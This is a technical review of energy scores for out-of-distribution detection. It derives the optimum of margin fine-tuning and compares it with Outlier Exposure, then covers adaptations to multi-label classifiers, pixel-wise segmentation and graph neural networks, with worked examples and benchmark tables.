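Energy-margin fine-tuning pushes the scores of training images and auxiliary outliers towards opposite margins. The margins alone don't show what score an input should get if it could plausibly belong to either group. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived that score, which is a rescaled probability that the input came from the training data rather than the outliers. It therefore depends on the outliers as much as on the training data.

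### The optimum of the margin loss

Write p(in | x) for the probability that x is a training image, given that it is either a training image or an outlier. The loss averages each set separately, so the two sets count equally however many images they contain, and

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the training images and the outliers. With $q$ short for p(in | x), the expected loss at x is proportional to

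$$q\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \left( q \max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-q) \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2 \right)$$

The first term, the classification loss, depends only on the class probabilities, and the rest depends only on the free energy. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits can give the free energy any value without changing the class probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the two parts separately. As in ordinary training, the classification loss is lowest when the predicted class probabilities match the true ones.

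For the energy part, suppose that $m_{\text{in}}$ is below $m_{\text{out}}$. If E(x) is below both margins, only the outlier penalty applies, and raising E(x) reduces it. If E(x) is above both, only the training penalty applies, and lowering E(x) reduces that. The minimum lies between the margins, where the derivative is zero:

$$2q\,(E(x) - m_{\text{in}}) + 2(1-q)\,(E(x) - m_{\text{out}}) = 0$$

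The best free energy is therefore the average of the two margins, weighted by q and 1 − q. Reversing the sign gives the energy score:

$$S^*(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, this becomes S\*(x) = 18 p(in | x) + 5. The score is 23 for an input certain to be a training image, 14 for one equally likely to be either a training image or an outlier, and 5 for one certain to be an outlier. Scores above 23 in the first case and below 5 in the last are equally good, because the hinge penalty is zero there too.

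The weight λ no longer appears, and the margins only rescale and shift the score. In theory, any pair of margins in the right order gives the same ranking, and therefore the same AUROC and FPR95. Liu and colleagues found that setting $m_{\text{in}}$ too low made detection worse, which must then be due to the optimisation rather than the target.

The optimum increases strictly with p(in | x), so it gives the same detector as an ideal binary discriminator, a classifier trained only to separate training images from outliers. It is not a density, because it also depends on the outliers. Suppose the training images and the outliers both have density 10 at input A, and have densities 1 and 0.1 at input B. A gets a score of 14 and B gets 21.4, although the training data are ten times denser at A. If the outliers' density at A were 1 instead, A's score would also be 21.4, with the same training data.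 The scores would rank inputs by training density only if the outliers were spread evenly over all possible inputs, like uniform noise.

The result assumes unlimited capacity, perfect minimisation and data that cover the whole input space. Real fine-tuning uses finite sets of training images and outliers, which ideally have no images in common. A flexible network could satisfy both margins on every image in these sets, and its score for a new image would then depend on how it generalises. The loss doesn't constrain the score where neither training images nor outliers occur.

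### How the optimum differs from that of Outlier Exposure

The same paper derives the optimum for Outlier Exposure (OE). For an input x, the ideal OE classifier mixes the true class probabilities with uniform ones:

$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}$$

The largest class probability, which OE uses as the detection score, depends on both whether the input looks like a training image and how clearly it belongs to one class. With ten classes, an input that has a 90% chance of being a training image but is evenly split between two classes has an OE score of 0.46 and an ideal energy score of 21.2. Another input has only a 60% chance of being a training image but would certainly belong to one class if it were. Its OE score is higher, at 0.64, but its ideal energy score is lower, at 15.8.

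Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which OE fails because it uses class information. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, and the outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier gives every country the same probability for a photograph of that side. OE also trains it to give every country the same probability for poker chips, so its probabilities can't distinguish that side of the coin from a chip. A discriminator can distinguish them, and so can an ideal energy score, which would be 23 for the coin and 5 for the chip.

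A classifier with an extra class for outliers can use either kind of score. One minus the probability of the extra class is p(in | x), which ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal energy score. The largest probability among the ordinary classes is p(in | x) multiplied by the classifier's confidence, and this product is close to the OE score.

### The matched experiment

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods in practice using one architecture, a 40-layer WideResNet, and one set of outliers, about 9 million photographs from OpenImages shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. The match is close but not exact, because they trained the OE and extra-class networks from scratch for 100 epochs but used the energy margins to fine-tune an ordinary classifier for 10 epochs.

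The table gives FPR95 and classification accuracy as percentages. The mean covers seven test collections for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. "Other CIFAR" is the FPR95 on images from whichever CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10, mean | Other CIFAR | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, mean | Other CIFAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 53.01 | 60.43 | 95.16 | 67.57 | 80.55 | 77.16 |
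| Energy margins, energy | 18.59 | 65.60 | 94.13 | 35.91 | 92.76 | 73.47 |
| OE, MSP | 15.20 | 54.05 | 95.06 | 35.03 | 84.64 | 77.19 |
| Extra class, one minus its probability | 18.83 | 72.00 | 95.21 | 31.14 | 93.94 | 77.61 |
| Extra class, largest ordinary probability | 16.52 | 55.16 | 95.21 | 33.32 | 84.50 | 77.61 |

All the methods trained with outliers do far better on average than the ordinary classifier, and they differ much less from one another. OE's mean FPR95 is lower than energy's by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of OE's mean FPR95 was 0.32 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on CIFAR-100, so the two methods are nearly tied on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not repeat the energy runs, so we don't know how much energy's results vary.

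Energy fine-tuning did worse than no outlier training on the other CIFAR dataset. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 76.90%, against 89.61% for the ordinary classifier's MSP. The equivalence with a discriminator helps explain this. CIFAR-100 images look much more like CIFAR-10 images than like shrunken OpenImages photographs, so a network that separates CIFAR-10 from OpenImages will tend to score them as in-distribution. The extra-class network had the same weakness when the score was one minus the probability of the extra class, but most of it disappeared when the score included the classifier's confidence. Both scores come from the same network, so this improvement is due to the change of score, not to different training.

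The theory suggests a similar remedy for energy. With margins of −23 and −5, one could estimate p(in | x) as (S(x) − 5)/18 and multiply it by the MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't test this.

The results also differ from what the theory predicts. On SVHN house numbers, the CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned with energy margins had an FPR95 of 39.48%, while the extra-class network had 11.58%, even though their scores should rank inputs identically. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, although the derivation implies that the energy penalties need not affect classification. Limited capacity or the short fine-tuning run could explain either result.

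### Why the original advantage did not reappear

In Liu and colleagues' original experiment, energy margins clearly beat OE on both CIFAR datasets. The training outliers came from Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR photographs, so switching to OpenImages could have removed energy's lead.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with Liu and colleagues' own fine-tuned networks and the OE networks its inventors released, all trained with Tiny Images. Energy's mean FPR95 was 9.01% on CIFAR-10 and 32.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.27% and 34.89% for OE. Using Tiny Images, the original outlier set, helped both methods on CIFAR-10 but did not restore energy's large advantage over OE. It also removed most of the accuracy loss. The energy networks correctly classified 95.22% of CIFAR-10 test images and 75.70% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 94.84% and 75.96% for ordinary classifiers.

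The choice of test images accounts for some of the change. In the OpenImages experiment on CIFAR-10, nearly all of OE's lead came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images, the two collections most like the training data, and Liu and colleagues' six-collection average included neither. Energy and OE tied on scenes and both kinds of noise, each with an FPR95 of zero.

A stronger OE network probably accounts for more of the drop in energy's advantage. More than half of energy's original advantage on CIFAR-100 came from SVHN, where it led by 37 points. With the released networks, OE had an FPR95 of 34.41% on SVHN and energy had 20.61%, a gap of 14 points. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned their OE network for 10 epochs, while the released one appears to have had a full training run. However, no experiment isolates the effect of training length, and energy's result also changed, so the two evaluations can't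 have been identical.

### Later comparisons

Two later papers each compared both methods under a single training schedule. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) trained a 101-layer DenseNet for 100 epochs with every outlier method, using a shrunken version of ImageNet as outliers. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers, and for 4 epochs on ImageNet, with part of the larger ImageNet-21K as outliers. All values are in %.

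| Comparison | FPR95, OE | FPR95, energy margins | Accuracy, OE | Accuracy, energy margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 9.66 | 4.62 | 94.12 | 92.92 |
| Ming and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 19.54 | 19.25 | 74.25 | 72.39 |
| Shen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 13.76 | 18.15 | 94.51 | 94.51 |
| Shen and colleagues, ImageNet | 61.94 | 66.94 | 75.90 | 74.19 |

Of the four comparisons, energy is clearly better in one, OE is clearly better in two, and one is a tie. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because energy did better when both methods had a full training run and OE did better when both had a short one. Energy also did better on the apple leaves in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, where both methods started from the same classifier. That study is small, and its author tuned each method with only a limited search.

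The CIFAR-10 figures in Shen and colleagues' paper come from the earlier *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), so they aren't a new replication. On ImageNet, neither method matched a normalised Mahalanobis detector that used no outliers and had an FPR95 of 49.54%.

Ming and colleagues give their margins as −7 for training images and −25 for outliers, the same reversal as in Liu and colleagues' main text. The strong results suggest that the misprint wasn't in the code.

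### How much the outliers matter

The derivation predicts that the fine-tuned score will change with the outliers, and Shen and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning can worsen detection on some image collections. With Tiny ImageNet as outliers, the energy-tuned CIFAR-10 network rejected every image in iSUN and LSUN-Resize at the 95% threshold. But on the Places365 scenes, its FPR95 was 58.39%, compared with 40.22% for the energy score without fine-tuning, and its AUROC fell from 89.91% to 68.32%. OE had an FPR95 of 44.86% on the same scenes.

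One likely reason is that the network learned traces of image resizing. Tiny ImageNet, iSUN and LSUN-Resize all contain shrunken photographs, and a discriminator that recognises the shrinking would score perfectly on the last two without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Bitterwolf and colleagues observed a similar failure. When they resized the outliers with a different method from the one used for the training images, their discriminator separated the two training sets perfectly but failed to generalise to the test collections.

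Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained on a deliberately narrow set of outliers, the house numbers in SVHN. A discriminator that shared its features with a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 100% on new house numbers but averaged only 58% on seven other datasets. Multiplying its output by the classifier's confidence raised that average to 90%. They didn't fine-tune an energy score on these outliers, but an ideal one would rank inputs the same way as the discriminator, so it could fail in the same way.

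The variety of the outliers seems to matter more than their number once there are enough of them. *Diversified Outlier Exposure* found that less varied outliers raised OE's FPR95. *DOS* (2023), which selects a diverse sample of outliers, reports that most methods got much worse with the 300,000-image subset of Tiny Images and attributes this to the subset's small size. Yet DOS's own FPR95 changed by only 1.26% when it used a quarter of a different outlier set, drawn from 990 ImageNet classes. When Ming and colleagues tripled the number of randomly chosen outliers in energy training on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

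Choosing outliers that are hard to distinguish from training images had a larger effect. Ming and colleagues fitted a linear model to the network's features to estimate the boundary between training images and outliers. In every epoch they drew one plausible set of weights for this model, scored 400,000 candidates and trained on the 50,000 closest to the boundary. With the same energy loss, FPR95 fell from 4.62% to 2.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 15.14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is many times the difference between energy and OE. But selection can't add kinds of image that the outlier set lacks, and the gain almost disappeared in Shen and colleagues' comparison with Tiny ImageNet outliers, from 18.15% with random selection to 17.81% with careful selection.

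*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure (OE), using a varied set of photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most collections of unfamiliar objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like those photographs. The network also became more than 10% less accurate on familiar objects photographed or processed under different conditions. The experiment did not include energy margins, which penalise the same kind of outliers and could reduce accuracy in the same way.

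## Energy scores for multi-label classifiers, image segmentation and graphs

The energy score was designed for classifiers that give each input one set of logits and one class. Researchers have adapted it to multi-label classifiers, which can give one photo several labels; segmentation networks, which label every pixel; and graph networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another.

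### Several labels for one image

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. Label k has a single logit, and its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{1 + e^{f_k(x)}}$$

This is a softmax over two logits, $f_k$ for "present" and a fixed 0 for "absent", so the energy score of the decision is $\log(1 + e^{f_k})$. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, add these scores over all K labels and call the result JointEnergy:

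$$J(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{f_k(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the labels are dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog and a cat has logits 3, 3 and −4, and a photograph of a dog alone has logits 3, −4 and −4. The maximum logit is 3 for both. A logit of 3 adds 3.05 to JointEnergy and a logit of −4 adds only 0.02, so the first photograph scores 6.12 and the second scores 3.08.

Since $1 - p_k = 1/(1 + e^{f_k})$, each term equals $-\log(1 - p_k)$, and the sum is

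$$J(x) = -\log \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

If the labels are independent given the image, the product is the classifier's probability that none of them applies. The product is 0.002 for the first photograph and 0.046 for the second. JointEnergy therefore ranks images by the probability that at least one label applies. This suits the task, because Wang and colleagues count an image as OOD if none of the training labels applies to it.

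The label probabilities completely determine JointEnergy. The logit for "absent" is fixed at 0, so any change to $f_k$ changes $p_k$ and the training loss. With the ordinary energy score, adding the same constant to every logit changes the score but not the softmax probabilities or the loss.

For the same reason, JointEnergy isn't a density. If one kind of street scene became ten times as common in the training data, with the same labels, its density would rise but its ideal JointEnergy would stay the same. Wang and colleagues derive a link to density by assuming that the density of images with label k is proportional to $1 + e^{f_k}$. By Bayes' rule, that density is also proportional to $p_k\,p(x)$. Both can be true only if $p(x)$ is proportional to $1/(p_k(1 - p_k))$ for every label at once. An image with a 1% chance of containing a dog would then have to be about 25 times as dense as one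 with a 50% chance, whatever else it showed.

The score can also be high when many labels each contribute weak evidence. With 80 labels, an image with a logit of −2 for every label, or a probability of 12%, has a JointEnergy of 10.15, while an image with two clear labels at 3 and the other 78 at −4 has only 7.51.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on separate networks trained on MS-COCO (80 labels), PASCAL VOC (20) and NUS-WIDE (81). The OOD images came from 20 ImageNet categories outside the training labels, such as dolphins, sunflowers and croissants for the first two datasets. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in %.

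| Score | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.90 / 73.70 | 74.05 / 79.32 | 88.50 / 60.81 |
| Maximum logit | 43.53 / 89.11 | 45.06 / 89.22 | 56.46 / 83.58 |
| Sum of logits | 95.46 / 61.81 | 87.18 / 72.68 | 96.53 / 51.75 |
| Sum of probabilities | 45.04 / 89.32 | 38.57 / 86.53 | 50.84 / 83.82 |
| JointEnergy | 33.48 / 92.70 | 41.01 / 91.10 | 48.98 / 88.30 |

The MSP is a poor baseline here because softmax probabilities sum to 1, so labels that are both present have to share the total. The MSP is 0.998 for the photograph of the dog alone but only 0.50 for the dog and cat together. Compared with the maximum logit, which doesn't have this problem, JointEnergy lowers FPR95 by 4 to 10 points and raises AUROC by 2 to 5. The sum of probabilities has a lower FPR95 than JointEnergy on PASCAL VOC, but JointEnergy has the best AUROC on all three collections.

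JointEnergy's gain comes from summing the label energies. Using only the largest label energy gave exactly the same AUROCs as the maximum logit, because $\log(1 + e^{f})$ always increases with f. Summing the logits instead fails because the many absent labels contribute large negative numbers, whereas in JointEnergy they contribute almost nothing. On MS-COCO, summing only the three largest label energies gave an FPR95 of 37.85%, so a few strong labels account for more than half of the improvement.

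Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a 101-layer residual network. JointEnergy again beat the maximum logit on all three datasets, but its lead in FPR95 on MS-COCO shrank from 10 points to 3 (31.51% against 34.54%). With textures as the OOD images, the lead was 1.5 to 2 points on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC and 7 points on NUS-WIDE.

### An energy for every pixel

A segmentation network for driving labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on by computing a set of logits for it. Applying the energy formula to each pixel's logits produces a map of scores, in which a lost crate on the road should appear as a patch of low values.

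Unfamiliar pixels are rare, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million pixels belong to an unfamiliar crate, and a detector catches 950 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then raises 9,990 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of the flagged pixels show the crate. Segmentation papers therefore report average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. Their FPR95 follows OpenOOD's convention, with anomalous pixels as the positives.

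Many false alarms occur at the edges of familiar objects. For example, in a model with classes car, road and sky, a pixel well inside a car might have logits 10, 2 and 0, and a pixel on the road 2, 10 and 0. Both have an energy score of 10.00. If the logits change smoothly from one to the other, a pixel on the edge has logits 6, 6 and 0 and a score of only 6.69. The maximum logit has dropped by 4, and the tie adds back only 0.69. More generally, the log of a sum of exponentials is a convex function, so the score at the average of two sets of logits can't exceed the average of their scores.

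*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier remedy that replaces suspicious scores on boundaries with those of nearby pixels away from the boundary. The paper's own method, PEBAL, instead gives the network an extra class for abstaining and fine-tunes it on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

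For a pixel whose correct class is y, the abstention part of the loss is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\right), \qquad a = S(x)^2$$

The paper writes this formula with logits, but the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so the formula here uses probabilities. The loss gives partial credit for abstaining, dividing the abstention probability by the square of the energy score. At a score of 12 it divides by 144, which leaves almost no credit. At a score of 6 it divides by 36, which leaves four times as much. Because the score is squared, a pixel at −12 gets the same penalty as one at 12.

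PEBAL also uses the two energy margins from outlier fine-tuning, set at −12 for familiar pixels and −6 for pasted ones. The pasted objects come from 297 COCO photographs. Two smaller terms penalise large energies and differences between neighbouring pixels. Tian and colleagues train only the network's final block. At test time they ignore the abstention class and use the ordinary energy score, smoothed over nearby pixels.

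They compared the result with three scores that need no outlier training. LostAndFound and its relabelled subset in the Fishyscapes benchmark contain real obstacles on roads, Fishyscapes Static has objects blended into street scenes, and Road Anomaly has photographs of animals, rocks and other hazards. Each cell gives AP, where higher is better, then FPR95, both in %.

| Score | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes, real | Fishyscapes, Static | Road Anomaly |
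|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.20 / 18.56 | 4.59 / 40.59 | 19.09 / 23.99 | 15.72 / 71.38 |
| Maximum logit | 65.45 / 15.56 | 14.59 / 42.21 | 38.64 / 18.26 | 18.98 / 70.48 |
| Energy | 66.37 / 15.69 | 16.05 / 41.78 | 41.68 / 17.78 | 19.54 / 70.17 |
| PEBAL | 78.29 / 0.81 | 58.81 / 4.76 | 92.08 / 1.52 | 45.10 / 44.58 |

Energy has a higher AP than the MSP on all four sets, but the maximum logit does almost as well. With a different network, energy did worse than both on Fishyscapes Static, with an FPR95 of 37.32%, compared with 28.50% for the maximum logit and 34.10% for the MSP.

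PEBAL's improvement is far larger than any of these differences. On LostAndFound, the energy margins alone reduced FPR95 from 15.69% to 8.92%, and abstention with a fixed penalty alone reduced it more, to 3.81%. Combining them gave 1.19%, and adding the two smaller terms reduced it to 0.81%.

The variety of outliers mattered less than it does for whole images. When Tian and colleagues pasted objects from a single COCO class (1% of the classes), AP on the real Fishyscapes obstacles was 53.57%, compared with 57.86% when they used 75% of the classes. This may be because the network partly learned to recognise pasting itself. PEBAL's very high AP on Fishyscapes Static, whose test objects are also added artificially, would fit this explanation, but nobody has isolated the effect in these experiments.

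### Adding a discriminator or feature geometry

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combine the energy score with a discriminator, a small extra output that estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier. Their anomaly score is

$$\log p(\text{out} \mid x) - S(x)$$

so a pixel looks anomalous if the discriminator flags it, if its energy score is low, or both. Like Grathwohl and colleagues, they read the sum of exponentials as an unnormalised density. They expected the two parts to fail in different ways, with the discriminator missing anomalies unlike the training outliers and the density accepting some that it should reject.

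But the training doesn't fit a density. It starts from a loss that raises the average energy score on street pixels and lowers it on pasted ones, so log Z cancels. If a pixel is a street pixel with probability q and both kinds count equally, the expected loss is proportional to (1 − 2q)S(x), where S(x) is the energy score. This has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the score rises if q is above one half, and as the score falls if q is below one half. The final loss omits the term that raises the score on street pixels, on the grounds that cross-entropy already does so, but cross-entropy doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

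In practice the energy term does most of the work. On the Fishyscapes validation images, the parts performed as follows (in %, with the spread over the last three epochs of training):

| Score | Real obstacles, AP | Real obstacles, FPR95 | Static, AP | Static, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 42.9 ± 4.2 | 42.1 ± 7.0 | 47.8 ± 5.0 | 41.6 ± 8.3 |
| Energy term | 60.5 ± 2.6 | 7.4 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 0.7 |
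| Both | 63.8 ± 2.9 | 6.1 ± 0.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |

Adding the discriminator to the energy term improves AP by 3.3 points on the real obstacles, which is about as much as the results vary between epochs. The improvement on Static is clearer, at 5.8 points.

On Fishyscapes' hidden test images, DenseHybrid and PEBAL performed similarly on real obstacles, with APs of 43.9% and 44.17% and FPR95s of 6.2% and 7.58%, respectively. PEBAL did much better on Fishyscapes Static, with an AP of 92.38% against DenseHybrid's 72.3%. On another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, DenseHybrid reached an AP of 78.0% for large anomalies and 87.1% for small obstacles, compared with 28.0% and 15.7% for the MSP.

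Grcić and colleagues also measured how much anomaly detection lowers segmentation quality. On StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street scenes, they set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels and relabelled every flagged pixel as unknown. With DenseHybrid, segmentation quality, measured by how well predicted and true regions overlap, fell from 63.0% before this step to 45.8% when the measure included the detector's mistakes. With an energy detector trained with outliers, it fell from 63.3% to 42.7%. Both detectors therefore wrongly flag many pixels that the network had labelled correctly.

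*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines the energy score with a measure of feature geometry and needs no outlier training. The method finds the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary, then computes the proportion of a pixel's feature vector that lies along them. This ratio should be near 1 for a familiar pixel. The method rescales the ratio and the energy score to the same mean and spread on familiar images, then adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

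On miniMUAD, a small driving dataset with 19 familiar classes, combining the geometric ratio with energy gave an AUROC of 85.39%, compared with 82.80% for the ratio alone and 81.71% for energy alone, so the two signals partly complement each other. The entropy of predictions from several networks, which takes more computation, reached 81.24%, and its maps highlighted edges more than whole objects. The comparison gives only one value per method and omits the MSP and the maximum logit, so it doesn't establish whether energy is the best score to combine with the geometric ratio.

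The ranking also changed when the detector had to catch 98% of anomalous pixels, with the group of networks raising fewer false alarms than the combination. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some difficult familiar pixels have very low energy scores, and that the detector flags many of them at once when the threshold moves far enough to catch the last anomalies.

### Averaging energies over a graph

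In a graph, nodes represent items and edges represent the links between them. In Cora, a standard test graph, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network classifies a node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The node's energy is then computed from the resulting logits, as for any other input.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, propose GNNSafe, which then averages these energies over the edges. One step is

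$$E_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha E_i + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i} \sum_{j \sim i} E_j$$

where the sum runs over the $d_i$ neighbours of node i. They usually set α to 0.5 and take two steps. Suppose a node has a free energy of −2 and its neighbours average −8. With equal weights, it moves to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−8) = −5. Its energy score rises from 2 to 5, so it looks more familiar. If the node is an ordinary paper that the network found confusing, this corrects a mistake. If it is an OOD node linked to familiar ones, the step hides it.

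Wu and colleagues expect averaging to widen the energy gap between familiar and OOD nodes, but a simple calculation suggests a different mechanism. Suppose familiar nodes have a mean free energy of −8, OOD nodes have a mean of −2, and a fraction h of each node's neighbours are of its own kind. After one averaging step with α = 0.5, the means are −5 − 3h and −5 + 3h. The gap between them changes from 6 to 6h, so it can shrink but not grow, because h is at most 1.

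Averaging helps anyway because it reduces the scatter around the means. Suppose each node's energy varies independently around its group's mean with a standard deviation of 4, and each node has four neighbours. The standard deviation falls to 2.24 after one step. For normally distributed energies, the AUROC before averaging is 85.6%, and afterwards it depends on h:

| Share of neighbours of the same kind, h | Gap | AUROC after one step |
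|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 97.1% |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 82.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 68.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

Here averaging helps if more than about 56% of a node's neighbours are of its own kind. Real gains should be smaller, because a graph network already mixes neighbours' features, so neighbours' errors aren't independent. Each step multiplies the gap by h. With h = 0.9, two steps keep 81% of it and 64 steps keep about 0.1%. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the AUROC rising and then falling as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 64.

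Their main tests compare the plain energy score with GNNSafe on the same kind of network (AUROC in %).

| Graph and OOD nodes | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, other subgraphs | 33.59 | 51.24 | 66.82 |
| Arxiv, later papers | 63.91 | 64.20 | 71.06 |
| Cora, random graph | 70.90 | 71.73 | 87.52 |
| Cora, altered features | 85.39 | 86.15 | 93.44 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.36 | 91.40 | 92.80 |

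Averaging improves every result, while energy alone barely beats the MSP except on Twitch. The tests on Twitch and Cora's random graph suit averaging especially well because their OOD nodes belong to separate graphs, so no edge connects them to familiar nodes and h is 1. Nodes from left-out classes stay in the original graph, where such edges can exist, and averaging adds only 1.4 points in that test on Cora.

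A second version, GNNSafe++, adds the energy margins and trains on auxiliary OOD nodes. It reached an AUROC of 95.36% on Twitch, compared with 84.50% for margin training without averaging. A network can meet the margins without minimising the classification loss, although Wu and colleagues state otherwise. For example, a node whose three logits are all 30 has a free energy of −31.1, which satisfies any reasonable margin for familiar nodes, but the classifier gives every class the same probability.

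### When averaging fails

Graph researchers call a graph homophilic if linked nodes tend to belong to the same class and heterophilic if they often don't. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested GNNSafe on both kinds in *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025). Averaging raised the energy score's mean AUROC from 86.46% to 88.73% on four homophilic graphs but lowered it from 70.01% to 55.23% on three heterophilic graphs. Even without averaging, the energy score did no better than the MSP on the heterophilic graphs, where the MSP's mean AUROC was 70.25%.

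Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to links between unlike nodes. The separate results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation (AUROC in %).

| Graph | OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Random graph | 91.94 | 34.36 |
| Chameleon | Left-out classes | 59.92 | 52.18 |
| Actor | Random graph | 64.26 | 31.76 |
| Actor | Left-out classes | 55.00 | 51.60 |
| Cornell | Random graph | 83.09 | 74.66 |
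| Cornell | Left-out classes | 69.70 | 68.17 |

The largest losses occur with random graphs. If Chen and colleagues followed the original recipe, these OOD nodes have no edges to familiar ones, so mixing with familiar neighbours can't explain the losses. On Chameleon and Actor, the AUROC also falls well below 50%, which means averaging reversed the ranking. Mixing can't do that in the calculation above, where it can at most reduce the gap to zero.

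A few nodes with many links and extreme energies could cause a reversal, because each neighbour would take on part of their values. Yang and colleagues describe this spread but don't test it on heterophilic graphs. Their method, NODESAFE, reduces variation in the sum and length of the logit vectors before GNNSafe averages the energies. On Cora's random-graph test, FPR95 fell from 73.15% with GNNSafe to 25.63% with NODESAFE. On the left-out-class test, it fell only from 30.83% to 29.41%. The large gain on the first test fits the idea that averaging works by reducing scatter.

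Yang and colleagues also give limits for the energy score when a logit vector for C classes has a fixed Euclidean length M. Their upper limit, log C + M/√C, is too low. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 have a length of 5 and an energy score of 5.01, but the formula gives a maximum of 3.99. A correct upper limit is log C + M, so fixing the length still bounds the score.

*Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats averaging as a step that can follow any OOD score, so the benefit of averaging is largely separate from the case for energy. According to the paper's conference poster, averaging may fail when edges between familiar and OOD nodes dominate, which matches the role of h in the calculation. The 2024 paper's method, GRASP, adds edges to the graph to make averaging more reliable, as *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs*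 (2025) explains.

Links between nodes of different classes needn't harm detection if both nodes are in-distribution. When a physics paper cites a mathematics paper, the citation links two classes, but both papers should have low free energies if the network was trained on both subjects. Detection depends on whether linked nodes are both in-distribution or both OOD, which a graph's homophily measures only indirectly.

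### Later graph methods

Chen and colleagues' own method, DeGEM, drops averaging and trains an energy function as a density model. A graph encoder turns each node and its surroundings into a feature vector, and a separate output assigns that vector an energy. The density training resembles that of joint energy-based models, again with 20 sampling steps. DeGEM samples feature vectors because this is much easier than sampling whole graphs.

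DeGEM reached a mean AUROC of 97.08% on the homophilic graphs and 97.55% on the heterophilic ones. On a smaller set of four graphs, the ordinary energy score averaged 76.87%, and density training alone lowered this to 72.24%. The average rose to 87.82% when Chen and colleagues also trained the encoder to distinguish real nodes from nodes in a copy of the graph with shuffled features. Gathering features from up to five links away then raised it to 95.55%. DeGEM therefore still uses information from neighbours, but through the features instead of the scores. It learns the density of the feature vectors, not of the original nodes and links.

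Other methods also average energies across nodes, but change which nodes share energies or how the model is trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (2025) handles graphs with several types of node, such as papers and authors. It passes energies only between nodes of the same type, for example from one paper to another through a shared author, and then averages over the different kinds of path. *GOLD* (2025) combines GNNSafe's averaging with energy margins and generates its own outliers in the network's feature space, so it needs no auxiliary OOD nodes. *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation* includes the averaging in training so that the energies can adapt to it.

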